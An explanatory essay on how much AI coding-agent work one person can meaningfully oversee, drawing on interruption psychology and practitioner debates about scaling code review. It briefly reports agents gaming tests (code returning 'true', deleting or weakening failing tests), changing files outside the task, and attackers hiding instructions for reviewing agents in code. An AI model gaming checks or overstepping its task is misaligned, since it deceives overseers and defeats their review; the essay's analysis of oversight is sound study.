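# How much work can one person oversee? Attention limits, interruptions and the cost of resuming review

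## Review, monitoring and the limits of attention

Human oversight of automated work means checking what machines produce and stepping in when something goes wrong. How much of it one person can do depends on their attention. Software development is now an everyday example. An engineer opens three sessions with an AI coding tool: one to build a front-end feature for a website, one to fix a bug in the server code, and one to write tests. Each session runs an agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own and returns the result. The agent working on the bug stops with a question, which the engineer answers while the other two continue. Then the front-end agent finishes, and the engineer reviews the result and asks for a dark theme as well.

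Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) use this scenario as an illustration in *ParallelPilot*, and it is close to what they heard from 14 developers who regularly work this way. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. Most ran between two and four, though one described handing small, self-contained issues to 20 sessions in the cloud.

The engineer is both reviewing and monitoring. Review means judging a finished output, which in software is often a pull request, a proposed code change that its author submits for review before anyone merges it. Monitoring means watching a process for trouble while it runs, in this case noticing that an agent has stalled, gone in the wrong direction or asked for help. A pull request waits until the reviewer is ready, but a running agent does not. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification,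 which called for a quick response. Missing a request mostly wastes the agent's time, while a fault missed in review ends up in the product.

Some decisions fall between review and monitoring. Partway through a task, an agent may ask permission to run a command or read a file, and the engineer has to say yes or no on the spot. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, treats these approvals as separate from code review, because a command can delete data or a file read can expose a password without leaving any trace in the pull request for a reviewer to find.

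Review and monitoring also interfere with each other. An engineer who is reading closely can't watch the other sessions, and an alert from one of them interrupts the reading. One of Long and colleagues' interviewees, who was managing three sessions, sometimes missed alerts when absorbed in one of them. Another returned to a window and could no longer remember, or even find, the instructions given there.

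### The parts of an interruption

*Task Interruptions*, Trafton and Monk's review of the research, describes the timeline that most experiments use. Suppose the engineer is halfway through the front-end pull request when the session working on the bug signals that it needs an answer. That signal is the alert, as a ringing phone or a colleague at the door could be.

The interruption lag is the time between the alert and the moment the engineer turns to the other task. It may last a second or much longer, and people can use it to prepare to resume the first task. In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) gave some participants this interval and withheld it from others. Those who had it tended to rehearse what they would do next more than what they had just been doing, and they resumed work more easily.

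In another of Long and colleagues' examples, the agent interrupts an engineer with a question about whether a data-import tool that has run out of retries should stop or just skip the record. To answer, the engineer has to recall what the tool is for, perhaps open a file, decide, and type a reply.

The resumption lag is the time between the end of the interruption and the first action back on the interrupted task. The engineer spends this time working out where they had stopped reading and what to do next. Experimenters like this measure because a first click or keystroke is easy to time. It is less informative in a code review, because the first action may be a scroll down the page, which the engineer can do before recovering any understanding of the change.

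People are still slow after their first action back on a task. Altmann and Trafton (2007), in *Timecourse of recovery from task interruption*, sampled more than 13,000 interruptions and found that response times fell along a smooth curve over about the first ten responses, or some 15 seconds. The reorientation cost is therefore all the extra time a person needs to rebuild an understanding of the task, including the slow work after the first action. The 15-second figure comes from a task made up of quick responses, and a reviewer returning to a half-read pull request has much more to rebuild.

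People rebuild this context partly from memory and partly by looking again. *On Reconstruction of Task Context after Interruption* (2010) argues that theories of resumption had dealt almost entirely with memory, although in many tasks people re-read the information they need. The balance probably differs between review and monitoring. A pull request normally hasn't changed since the engineer left it, so their memory of it still applies, whereas running sessions have changed. *Resuming a Dynamic Task Following Increasingly Long Interruptions* (Labonté and Vachon, 2021) suggests that working memory may matter less when a situation keeps changing, especially after a long absence, and that people may recover by inspecting the scene again.

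### Attention as a limited resource

The idea that attention is the scarce input in such work goes back at least to a lecture by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon, *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (Simon, 1971). Simon observes that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat lettuce. Information likewise consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In extracts reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), Simon adds that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient, so the cost of a newspaper includes the time spent reading it.

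*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes a story about a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world events grew lively. The office bought much faster line printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the foreign minister, could deal with the larger volume of messages. Engineers who review the output of coding agents are in a similar position. Long and colleagues cite figures showing that an agent writes 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a person concentrating reads 20 to 40. By these figures, an agent produces code 3.5 to 10 times as fast as a person can read it while it is writing.

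Simon also argued that a new computer or department reduces the load on everyone else only if it takes in more of the information they used to receive than it puts out. A tool that reads a pull request and writes four pages of comments may well fail this test.

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist on the same panel, thought of attention as a series of operations. In Caulfield's summary, a person must recognise what deserves notice, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. A reviewer who has looked at every line of a change has completed perhaps two of these six steps.

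The psychologist Daniel Kahneman supplied a model of what goes on in the reader's head, which Simon's argument barely covers. In *Attention and Effort*, Kahneman (1973) proposed that a person's capacity for mental work has a general limit, and that people can divide this capacity quite freely among the things they are doing. A driver chatting to a passenger falls silent when about to turn into traffic, because the turn takes capacity that the conversation was using. Performance falters when an activity gets less capacity than it needs, either because the person has too little in total or because the capacity is going elsewhere.

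Kahneman thought the limit on attention rises and falls with arousal, or how alert the body is. A schoolboy reading a detective story in class is attending to the wrong thing, but a drowsy one "has less attention to pay". Kahneman also argued that people cannot simply decide to try harder. He asks the reader to multiply 83 by 27 mentally, then to hold four digits in memory for ten seconds as if life depended on it, and suggests that nobody can work as hard at the second task as at the first. In his view, the task determines the effort, which rises as the task gets harder, but by less than the demand does. He called this conclusion tentative and the cash-incentive experiment he cited for it far from conclusive. If it holds for review, a manager who tells an engineer to concentrate harder on a change that looks easy may achieve little.

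Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) point out in *The Economics of Attention* that what people call attention is strictly a collection of separate capacities with limits at several stages of processing, although they consider a single pool a reasonable simplification for many purposes. In *Is Attention Really Effort?*, Bruya and Tang (2018) re-examine Kahneman's equation of attention with effort, which they say researchers have rarely questioned. Kahneman himself accepted that two tasks can also clash because both need the same mechanism; for example, a person can look closely at only one place at a time. Even if these criticisms are right, close attention given to one output is not available for another at the same moment, which is enough for the question of how much someone can oversee.

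An overseer's attention budget is the number of hours they can spend overseeing work at an acceptable quality of attention. Either the hours or the quality can run out first. An engineer who sets aside six hours for review but skims through the last two has a budget closer to four. Interruptions reduce both. The time away and the time spent reorienting come out of the hours, and any context the engineer fails to rebuild lowers the quality of the remaining reading.

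Of the 203 developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 83 per cent said that agents reduced their workload, but 63 per cent rated at least five out of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of the respondents said both. The activity that most often got a high rating was understanding and reviewing code they had not written, followed closely by keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. They do suggest that saving time on writing code does not necessarily give developers the same amount of time in which they can check it attentively.

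### What counts as examining an output

A meaningful examination is one that would probably have exposed a serious fault if there had been one. In the import tool example, suppose the engineer told the agent to skip failed records but report each one. One reviewer runs the example that came with the task, sees the records arrive and approves the change. Another feeds in a record that fails on every retry and checks whether the tool reports it. If the code is sound, both reviewers correctly approve it, but only the second would have noticed if the tool had been silently dropping failed records.

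The definition therefore depends on whether the check can detect faults, even if it finds none. Detection need not be certain, and trivial faults, such as a misspelt comment, do not count.

A reviewer's own impression and a record of their activity can both be misleading guides to whether a review was meaningful. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three measures of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people believe they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as running the code, reopening the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed a fault planted by the experimenters. The measures gave different results in the paper's experiment, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Of the 71 tasks that contained a silent defect (a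 fault that passes the visible checks), participants went beyond the compulsory check in 65, but produced evidence capable of revealing the defect in 35 and fixed it in 28.

Dissanayake and colleagues had interviewed 12 regular AI users beforehand, and those interviews help explain how someone can be busy without examining anything. One user described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked, which would appear in a log as plenty of human involvement.

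This definition of effective oversight requires a known fault. Most outputs in ordinary work have no planted fault, and many have no serious fault at all, so a single approval doesn't show whether the reviewer examined the output meaningfully. To find out, an organisation has to estimate how often review is meaningful across many outputs, either by planting faults or by counting missed faults that are discovered later.

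### Three quantities that are easily confused

Claims about how much one person can oversee may refer to the number of processes the person supervises at once, the number of outputs they approve in a day, or the number they meaningfully examine in a day. The most robots, vehicles or software agents that one person can supervise at once is called the fan-out, and robotics researchers have a formula for it. Supervisory throughput, the number of outputs one overseer examines in a given time, is less informative when the standard of examination is lower.

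Practitioners report that coding agents can produce more work than one person can closely review. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, runs several agents in parallel but says he can focus on reviewing and landing only one significant change at a time. He gives the other agents jobs that add little to his load, such as research that doesn't change the code he plans to keep. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents generate. Even among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

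Better tools can increase output without clearly improving oversight. Long and colleagues built a dashboard that plans parallel agent sessions, logs them and flags those that need an answer. They had 16 developers do matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, the developers completed tickets (individual work items) at a 63 per cent higher rate and supervised on average one more agent at peak. Their sense of control and their sense of having redirected the agents successfully did not improve significantly. These results do not show whether checking kept pace with the extra output, because feelings of control are a poor proxy for the quality of checking and ticket counts do not measure it.

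In a hypothetical example, an engineer has four good hours a day for review and supervises four agents, which each deliver three pull requests a day. A check that would probably expose a serious fault takes 40 minutes. The engineer can approve all twelve pull requests, since approval takes one click, but can meaningfully examine only six. With six agents, the engineer may approve eighteen pull requests a day but can still meaningfully examine only six, or fewer if the extra agents keep interrupting the review.

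## Three views of how far human review can be scaled

The engineer in the last example receives twelve pull requests a day and can properly examine six. People who work with coding agents disagree about what to change. Some would run fewer agents, so that the engineer has time to check all their output. Others think most of the 40 minutes spent on each check is wasted, and that better tools and more reliable agents can save that time. Still others would stop asking a person to examine every change and rely on different safeguards.

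This dispute has relied little on systematic evidence. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, observe that vendors, standards bodies, researchers and people on social media have done most of the arguing. Their study is an exception, with 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses from one large software company. Most of the other figures come from people describing how they work and don't include a count of the faults they missed.

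### Attention as a serial resource

Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI-assisted programming, makes the plainest case that the limit on human review is low. Osmani (2026) observes in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that launching an agent takes only a sentence, but somebody then has to check its work and reconcile it with whatever the other agents changed. He compares that person to a lock in the programming language Python that lets only one thread run at a time, however many a program has. The agents can all work at once, but any work that needs a real understanding of the system has to wait for the same person.

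Osmani draws on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much faster a job gets when several processors share it. If a fraction s of the job has to go through one person and n agents split the rest, the job runs 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n) times as fast as with one agent. If a quarter of the work is judgement that only the person can provide, eight agents make the job 2.9 times as fast, 20 agents make it 3.5 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than four times as fast.

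Osmani thinks adding an agent can do harm, although the formula alone implies that it never does. He argues that a person who returns to an agent has to rebuild the context from scratch, which takes minutes and never fully succeeds, so handling several complex tasks at once makes the results of all of them worse. He doesn't think people can overcome this by trying harder. They end up reviewing superficially, or accepting the agent's code because they no longer have the attention to form an opinion.

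In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), Osmani argues that how fast a person can review should determine how many agents they run, which for most people means a low single-digit number. His own limit is three or four. He also reviews in batches, makes agents prove with tests or screenshots whatever a machine can verify, and doesn't run complex tasks in parallel. For a two-hour session with three agents, he gives each a task whose result he can review in 30 minutes, for a total of 90 minutes of review. He finds that six half-supervised agents produce more overall, but that three produce more code he would merge without a second look.

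Osmani says part of the strain comes from agents he isn't looking at, because he knows one of them may be going wrong unnoticed. The number of agents he can oversee also depends on the work. Two agents on new architectural problems tire him faster than four on well-defined migrations, in which code moves from one system or version to another.

Other programmers have described the same limit. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) writes that when he first heard of engineers running several agents, he couldn't see the benefit because he already had trouble keeping up with one. In *New trend*, Gergely Orosz quotes Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, who had cut back on parallel agents: "it's only so much my mind can review!" Orosz had heard of successful use only from senior engineers. He suggests that they may be used to working this way because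 they often review two to five streams of other people's work.

Osmani treats the reviewer's capacity as fixed. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that it shrinks with use, that "oversight degrades the overseer". The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user and wants the task finished. Repeated permission requests wear down the user's attention, and the more work the agent does, the less practice the user gets in the skills needed to judge that work. Mitchell and her co-authors take this last point from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that a more capable system leaves its operator less prepared to step in when it fails.

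The position paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval, and tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training may then reward outputs of that kind, which are harder to review critically. The paper presents this loop as a risk that follows from known tendencies. Its evidence for declining skills covers several kinds of automation and AI use and includes self-reports, but research on agents specifically is still at an early stage.

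Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better tools help but will not solve the problem. They propose some themselves, such as showing the overseer a complete unit of work at once. But an explanation is only useful if the overseer reads it critically, and they think the capacity to do that is wearing out. A mistaken explanation can even increase trust in a mistaken output. A better interface also does little for someone who has been approving requests for hours, so Mitchell and colleagues ask employers to provide breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the underlying task without AI.

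*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for an Australian government department, describes a failure it calls oversight saturation. Reviewers who can't keep up with the agents begin to trust the output too readily or approve it by reflex. This can start long before a fault gets through, so an organisation may not notice the problem.

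Their main control is Osmani's rule applied to a whole organisation. Managers set a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk, and when the work exceeds it they slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The framework lists things to track, including the age of the approval queue, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Each organisation has to work out its own maximum. Automated rules can handle low-risk, reversible actions, so believing that attention is limited doesn't mean requiring a person to review everything.

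If attention does set a low limit, reviewers who take on too many agents should catch a smaller share of planted faults, even when each output comes with a good summary. They should also often fail to notice the decline, since Osmani says that being busy feels the same as being productive. The number of agents he runs himself is a rough guide to the limit. In January, *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (Osmani, 2026) described four or five agents running in the background and another three to five sessions that he followed closely. By April he had settled on three or four in all. He may have discovered how little he was checking, or his tasks may have become harder.

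### A ceiling that moves with tools and reliability

Those who expect the limit to rise mostly agree that people are the bottleneck today. Superset's *managing coding agents in parallel* reports that the company's staff reliably manage five to seven agents each and aimed to reach 100 each by the end of 2026. Superset makes a tool for managing agents this way, so it has a commercial interest in that number rising. It concedes that nobody can review 100 sets of code changes a day, and most of its agents already spend more time waiting for review than working.

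They argue that reviewers spend much of their time on work that needs very little judgement. An engineer may take 15 minutes to catch up on what an agent did, then start a server, click through to the right page and type feedback that a dozen earlier agents also needed. Superset therefore wants several review agents to look for different kinds of fault, and a "bouncer" agent to hold work back until it is finished or truly stuck. The agent that did the work then prepares a briefing with a summary, the relevant test results and a running preview open at the right page.

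In terms of Amdahl's law, Superset is trying to reduce s, the share of the work that must go through a person. In the earlier example s was a quarter, and it would have to fall to one per cent to raise the limit on the speed-up to 100. The engineer with four good hours a day would have 2.4 minutes for each of 100 outputs, but a meaningful examination took 40 minutes. Superset hopes that reviews will take seconds and that people will be able to do them on a phone between meetings. It judges every new feature by whether it reduces the time a person spends on each interaction with an agent. A feature could pass that test by making reviewers careless as well as by saving them work.

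The largest reported numbers come from Boris Cherny, who created the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, which sells it. In January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow*, he ran five sessions in numbered tabs and used notifications to know when one needed input. Osmani mentions another five to ten in Cherny's browser. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* that by June he was managing "maybe a few hundred" agents one morning and tens of thousands on some days.

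Cherny can't watch each of these agents, since giving 10,000 of them one second each would take nearly three hours. He explained that other agents, rather than the user, now prompt most agents, which makes his position more like an executive's than a supervisor's. goelh's *The Man Who Stopped Writing Code*, a second-hand account, reports that he ships dozens of pull requests a day and once shipped 150, which would be one every four minutes over a ten-hour day.

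Cherny justifies working this way by saying that machines do much of the checking. In a statement that Willison quoted in September, he argued that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people. He said Anthropic's safeguards include automatic style rules, many tests, automated code and security reviews, and daily fuzzing, in which a program feeds the software unexpected inputs to make it fail. Without these safeguards, he warned, the code can become messy and hard to maintain.

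Willison began as a sceptic. He found code much easier to review when he had written a detailed specification for it, since he had already chosen the problem and the approach. In November 2025, Willison (2025) said he was running "six coding agents in six terminal windows at once", which he called a delirium. By the following May he no longer read every line his agents wrote, even for production systems, because they had become more reliable at routine work. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) calls this disturbing, because he had always sharply distinguished professional work with agents from "vibe coding", or accepting code without reading it. A few months later he argued that the essential skill is verifying a change with confidence, and that reading every line was never the most effective way to do it.

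Reading less did not necessarily make the work less tiring. Osmani cites a conversation from around the same spring in which Willison said that running four agents in parallel left him worn out by 11 in the morning. Willison may have read less because his agents had become reliable enough to make that safe, or because he had got used to finding no faults. Only a count of the faults he missed could show which.

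| Who | When | Running at once | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison | November 2025 | 6 | Agents in separate terminal windows |
| Osmani | January 2026 | 7–10 | 4–5 in the background, 3–5 followed closely |
| Osmani | April 2026 | 3–4 | Agents whose work he reviews properly |
| Superset staff | Undated | 5–7 each | Agents they "reliably manage" |
| Cherny, in Osmani | January 2026 | 10–15 | 5 terminal sessions, 5–10 in a browser |
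| Cherny, in Goldman | June 2026 | Hundreds to tens of thousands | Mostly agents that other agents prompt |

If tools and agent reliability limit how much work one person can oversee, people with prepared briefings and better agents should be able to take on more work and still catch the same share of planted faults. A rise in the number of agents per person doesn't show this, because the number also rises when people check less.

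### Review without a human reader

A team at StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to computer systems, forbids people to write or review code (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). McCarthy founded the team with two colleagues in July 2025, after noticing that agents on long tasks had begun to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors.

The team then needed another way to check that its software worked. Ordinary tests were not enough, because agents found shortcuts, such as writing code that returns "true" whatever the input. An agent can also rewrite a test stored alongside the code. The team instead used scenarios, each describing a user carrying out a whole task. It often kept them outside the codebase, away from the coding agents. An AI model judges the results. The team measures satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios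 that would probably satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team built working imitations of the outside services its software depends on, including Slack and Google Drive.

Trials on this scale may well expose faults that someone reading the code would never notice, but they can still miss a situation for which nobody wrote a scenario. A single score also doesn't show how serious the failures are. If 990 of 1,000 runs are satisfactory, the score is 99 per cent whether the other ten show a badly laid-out page or a dismissed employee who can still log in.

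In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking at the code*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team three months after it started and seeing working demonstrations. He was surprised that anyone would build security software this way, but compared the hidden scenarios to aggressive testing by an outside team, which is expensive and very effective. The cost bothered him more. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison put at $20,000 a month. He found the method far less interesting at that price.

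*The End of Code Review*, a position paper by the computer scientist Martin Monperrus (2026), makes the case more generally. It begins with research on ordinary code review, in which reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and the author's intentions, and seldom found deep errors in logic. Monperrus argues that code from an agent is even harder to judge by reading because it looks plausible and consistent even when it is wrong, so reviewers approve it when the tests pass. Agents also keep producing more code, but reviewers can't keep up, so the queue grows and the reviews get more superficial.

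Osmani and Mitchell could accept nearly all of this, but they would conclude that people should slow the agents down or give reviewers better conditions. Monperrus reaches a different conclusion because he also weighs the time people spend on review against the faults they catch. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review. As automated review improves, there are fewer faults that only a person would catch, but human review takes as much time as before. He believes that reviewing routine changes already takes more time than it is worth.

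He would have an independent agent review each change. People would still review high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and anything the reviewing agent is unsure about. He accepts that two models may share a blind spot, and suggests that models specialised in security sign off on the security of a change. He also accepts that a model may silently approve something an unsure person would have questioned, so he would require several independent agents to agree and train them to admit uncertainty. He knows of no complete defence against attackers who hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code itself.

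Monperrus's evidence for the agents' ability relies heavily on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. The share solved by the best agents rose from under two per cent to over 70 per cent in about two years. But fixing a reported problem is a different task from finding an unreported one. The cost argument also depends on how many serious faults only a person would catch. Monperrus argues that this number is shrinking but doesn't measure it. Passing uncertain cases to a person won't help with a silent defect if the reviewing agent finds no reason to flag it.

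OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, non-binding guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, takes the opposite position. It says that every AI-generated change should have a human owner and that nobody should deploy the change until a person has reviewed and approved it. Approval by an AI reviewer is no substitute. Its reasons are that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a fault, and that faults can go undetected because agents sometimes get tests to pass by deleting the ones that fail or weakening what they check.

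Review to this standard takes a lot of attention. OWASP tells reviewers to go through every file in an agent's pull request, because agents often change files outside the task and reviewers who focus on the requested change miss the others. It calls missing these changes the most common failure in reviewing agents' work. That is a good reason to review more carefully, but it also supports Monperrus's claim that human review often gives little assurance.

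The volunteers who make Debian, a free operating system, voted on the use of AI in August 2026. The winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Contributors are expected to understand, review and test what the tools produce, and are responsible for whatever they submit. The text beat "none of the above" by 281 votes to 126. A proposed ban, justified partly on the grounds that AI contributions strain reviewers and can burn them out, fell far short of the three-to-one majority it needed. Newman and colleagues cite Debian and OWASP as requiring human review of every pull request. The winning text is narrower, because contributors can do the review themselves without a second person.

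Some of the objection to StrongDM's rule concerns responsibility more than attention. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the rule inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. Requiring a named person to approve each change would meet this concern even if that person barely looked, but it would not make anyone more likely to find a fault. Thorough automated testing might find many faults and still leave nobody answerable for the ones it missed.

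### Where the views part

The time it takes to resume a review matters most to the case for a low ceiling. If it takes 15 minutes to rebuild an understanding of a pull request, ten returns in a day take two and a half hours, and Osmani is right to be wary of adding another agent. A good briefing that cut this to a minute would reduce the daily total to ten minutes and make Superset's plan look much more realistic.

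It is also unclear how many processes one person can hold in mind. Practitioners give numbers from three to tens of thousands, largely because they are describing different kinds of supervision. A useful study would keep the supervisor's task for each process the same and add processes until performance fell, much as studies of fan-out do with robots.

The pace of review and the rarity of faults may affect how well people detect them. Suppose better agents cut serious faults from 100 in every 1,000 changes to ten, but reviewers who now rarely see a fault catch only 40 per cent of them instead of 80. The number that get through still falls from 20 to six, so the better agents more than make up for the worse reviewing, as those who expect the ceiling to rise would hope. But the reviewers now catch four faults in the hours in which they used to catch 80, which is Monperrus's reason for using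 their time elsewhere.

Tools may free reviewers' time or only move the work elsewhere. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56 per cent of respondents found it harder to keep up with review than before authors used AI to write code, and 22 per cent found it easier. Those who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up, but the tools may still help, because the most overloaded developers may be the keenest to adopt them. The paper also mentions another company, where an order to double output with AI brought a matching increase in review work. In the survey, 71 per cent of respondents said their reviewing had shifted towards design and intent, where Osmani and Superset both want human attention to go. But 47 per cent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they would have liked, and 19 per cent said they did so less often.

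Monperrus and OWASP both want people to concentrate on risky changes, but they disagree about which changes are risky. Monperrus would let an agent approve routine updates to the outside packages a program relies on. OWASP warns reviewers not to assume that changes to the files listing those packages are harmless because they look routine. AI tools sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and attackers register malicious ones under the invented names. If people closely examined a random sample of the changes an agent had approved, they would get some idea of how often it approves changes that a person should have reviewed.

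## Why resuming an interrupted task takes time

Osmani's advice to run only a few agents assumes that an engineer loses a lot of time whenever they return to a half-finished review. Psychologists have studied this kind of loss since the 1920s. In much of the recent work, students do simple computer tasks that the software interrupts for a few seconds to a minute. The experiments explain fairly well why people resume slowly and sometimes in the wrong place, but the delays they measure last seconds rather than the minutes Osmani is talking about.

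### How a suspended goal fades

Many of these experiments test the theory in Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for goals* (2002). They use "goal" to mean a mental note of something a person intends to do. They argue that people keep goals in ordinary memory rather than a special store, so goals fade, and newer ones make older ones harder to recall. Earlier theories often assumed that people keep suspended goals in a stack, as a computer does, so that the previous goal is still intact when they finish the current one.

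Each goal has an activation, a measure of how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. The formula is:

activation = ln(n / √T)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, n is the number of times the person has called the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since they formed it.

Suppose the engineer, halfway through the front-end pull request, sees that a form sends dates without a time zone and decides to check how the server reads them. If they call this goal to mind ten times in ten seconds, its activation is ln(10/√10), or about 1.15. If they don't think of it again, its activation falls to ln(10/√40), or about 0.46, by 40 seconds. Thinking of it another ten times in those 30 seconds would have kept it at 1.15. Activation falls by the same amount each time T quadruples, so the goal fades quickly at first and then more slowly, with the next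 equal loss taking until 160 seconds.

The simplified formula assumes that the person uses the goal at even intervals throughout its life. An interruption breaks that assumption, because the engineer thinks about the dates only before turning to the agent's question. The longer equation from which it is derived adds up a contribution from each use, inversely proportional to the square root of the time since that use. If the ten uses came at the start, one per second, the activation at 40 seconds is about −0.17 on the same scale. In the model, a person can't retrieve a goal whose activation is below zero unless something reminds them of it.

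Meanwhile, the engineer has formed a new goal of deciding what the import tool should do when it runs out of retries. This goal is more active because it is more recent. Altmann and Trafton call the activation of the most active competing goal the interference level, and a goal's activation has to exceed that level for it to direct behaviour reliably. Activation also fluctuates at random, so when two goals have similar activation, the wrong one sometimes directs behaviour.

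Rehearsal can keep a goal active. The engineer could raise n by thinking about the dates now and then while answering the agent. But this takes attention away from the answer, and a heavily rehearsed goal keeps interfering with other goals after the person has dealt with it.

The other remedy is a cue, such as seeing the date field in the form. A cue adds activation to the goals the person associates with it. It works only if the person had the cue and the goal in mind together before leaving the task, and it works better if it brings few other goals to mind. Three agent sessions in identical terminal windows would therefore make poor cues, since each window is a reminder of all three tasks.

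Altmann and Trafton tested the model by simulating how people solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which solvers must set aside the goal of moving a large disk while they move smaller ones. The simulation covered both move times and errors. It did not include outside interruptions, which Altmann and Trafton discuss as a further application of the theory.

### Recovery over the first few responses

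In a 2007 experiment, Altmann and Trafton had 375 students play a computer game in which they sent tanks against enemy positions and divided each tank's load between fuel and munitions. About 12 times in each 20-minute block, a simulated radar screen replaced the game for 30 to 45 seconds, and the students had to classify the objects on it. The game then reappeared exactly as they had left it.

The gradual recovery, over about ten responses, suggested that players were rebuilding a set of connected memories. Recalling one part of a plan makes the next part easier to recall, and the two together help with the one after that. Altmann and Trafton expressed this as a formula for response time:

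response time = F × e^(−A)

F is the time the first response takes, and A is the help the player gets from everything already recalled. If the link between neighbouring memories has a strength of 0.5, which is close to their estimates, A is 0 for the first response, 0.5 for the second and 0.75 for the third, and it approaches 1 over later responses.

If F is four seconds, which is also close to Altmann and Trafton's estimates, the first response takes 4.0 seconds, the second 2.4 and the third 1.9, and later ones approach 1.5. The extra time adds up to about 4.3 seconds, in line with the four to five seconds they report. About 40 per cent of it comes after the first response, so resumption lag does not include that part.

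The experiment measured only speed. Errors were hard to define in the game, and overall scores varied too much to show any effect, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the players made worse decisions after an interruption.

### Longer and more demanding interruptions

If goals fade, people should resume more slowly after a longer absence. *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis, 2008) tested this with 12 students who programmed a simulated video recorder by clicking its buttons. Every few seconds, the software hid the recorder and made them follow a moving aeroplane symbol with the mouse for 3, 8 or 13 seconds. The first click after an interruption took 1.55 seconds on average, compared with 0.95 seconds between clicks in sessions without interruptions. That first click took about 31 milliseconds longer for each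 extra second away.

Adding up these lags may overstate the time the students lost. Between interruptions they clicked every 0.51 seconds, much faster than in the uninterrupted sessions. People may hurry to make up for interruptions, which is one reason studies that time a whole task sometimes find that interruptions don't make it take longer.

A second experiment with 12 more students extended the interruptions to 58 seconds. A curve fitted to the results gives a lag of 1.24 seconds after 3 seconds away, 1.52 after 13 and 1.80 after 58. The lag began to level off between 13 and 23 seconds. Earlier studies that used interruptions of half a minute or more could easily have missed the effect of length, because most of the increase had already happened by then. Errors also rose, from 2 per cent of first clicks after the shortest interruptions to 10 per cent after those of 38 and 58 seconds.

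This levelling off fits the model, in which fading slows down, but only loosely. Under the rule that Altmann and Trafton used in 2007 to convert activation into time, the lag should grow with the square root of the time away. If it had kept growing that way after its rise between 3 and 13 seconds, it would have reached about 2.1 seconds after an interruption of 58 seconds. The students may have slowed the fading by rehearsing their next click while following the aeroplane.

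A third experiment therefore varied how much thinking the interruption required. During it, 12 students looked at a blank screen, 12 followed the aeroplane, and 12 heard a letter every 1.6 seconds and judged whether it came earlier or later in the alphabet than the previous one.

| During the interruption | Average resumption lag | Extra lag per second away | Wrong first clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
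| Blank screen | 1.32 s | 11 ms | 2% |
| Following the aeroplane | 1.61 s | 13 ms | 1% |
| Comparing spoken letters | 1.79 s | 39 ms | 6% |

The letter task left little room for rehearsal, and in that group the lag grew about three times as fast with time away as in the other two. The lag rose a little even with a blank screen, so having nothing else to do didn't fully keep the goal in memory. The aeroplane result is less dependable, because the same task had increased the lag by more than 30 milliseconds for each second away in the earlier experiments.

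An agent's question about retries is probably more like the letter task than the aeroplane, because answering it leaves little capacity for remembering the dates. By this account, a minute spent waiting for a page to load should harm a review less than a minute spent on another agent's problem.

### Resuming in the wrong place

People can also lose their place without slowing down much. In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) gave 300 students a repeating series of seven steps, one for each letter of UNRAVEL. At U, for example, students judged whether a character was underlined or italic, and at R whether a character was red or yellow. Every display contained the material for all seven steps, so students had to remember which step came next. About every six steps, they were interrupted and had to type a few characters.

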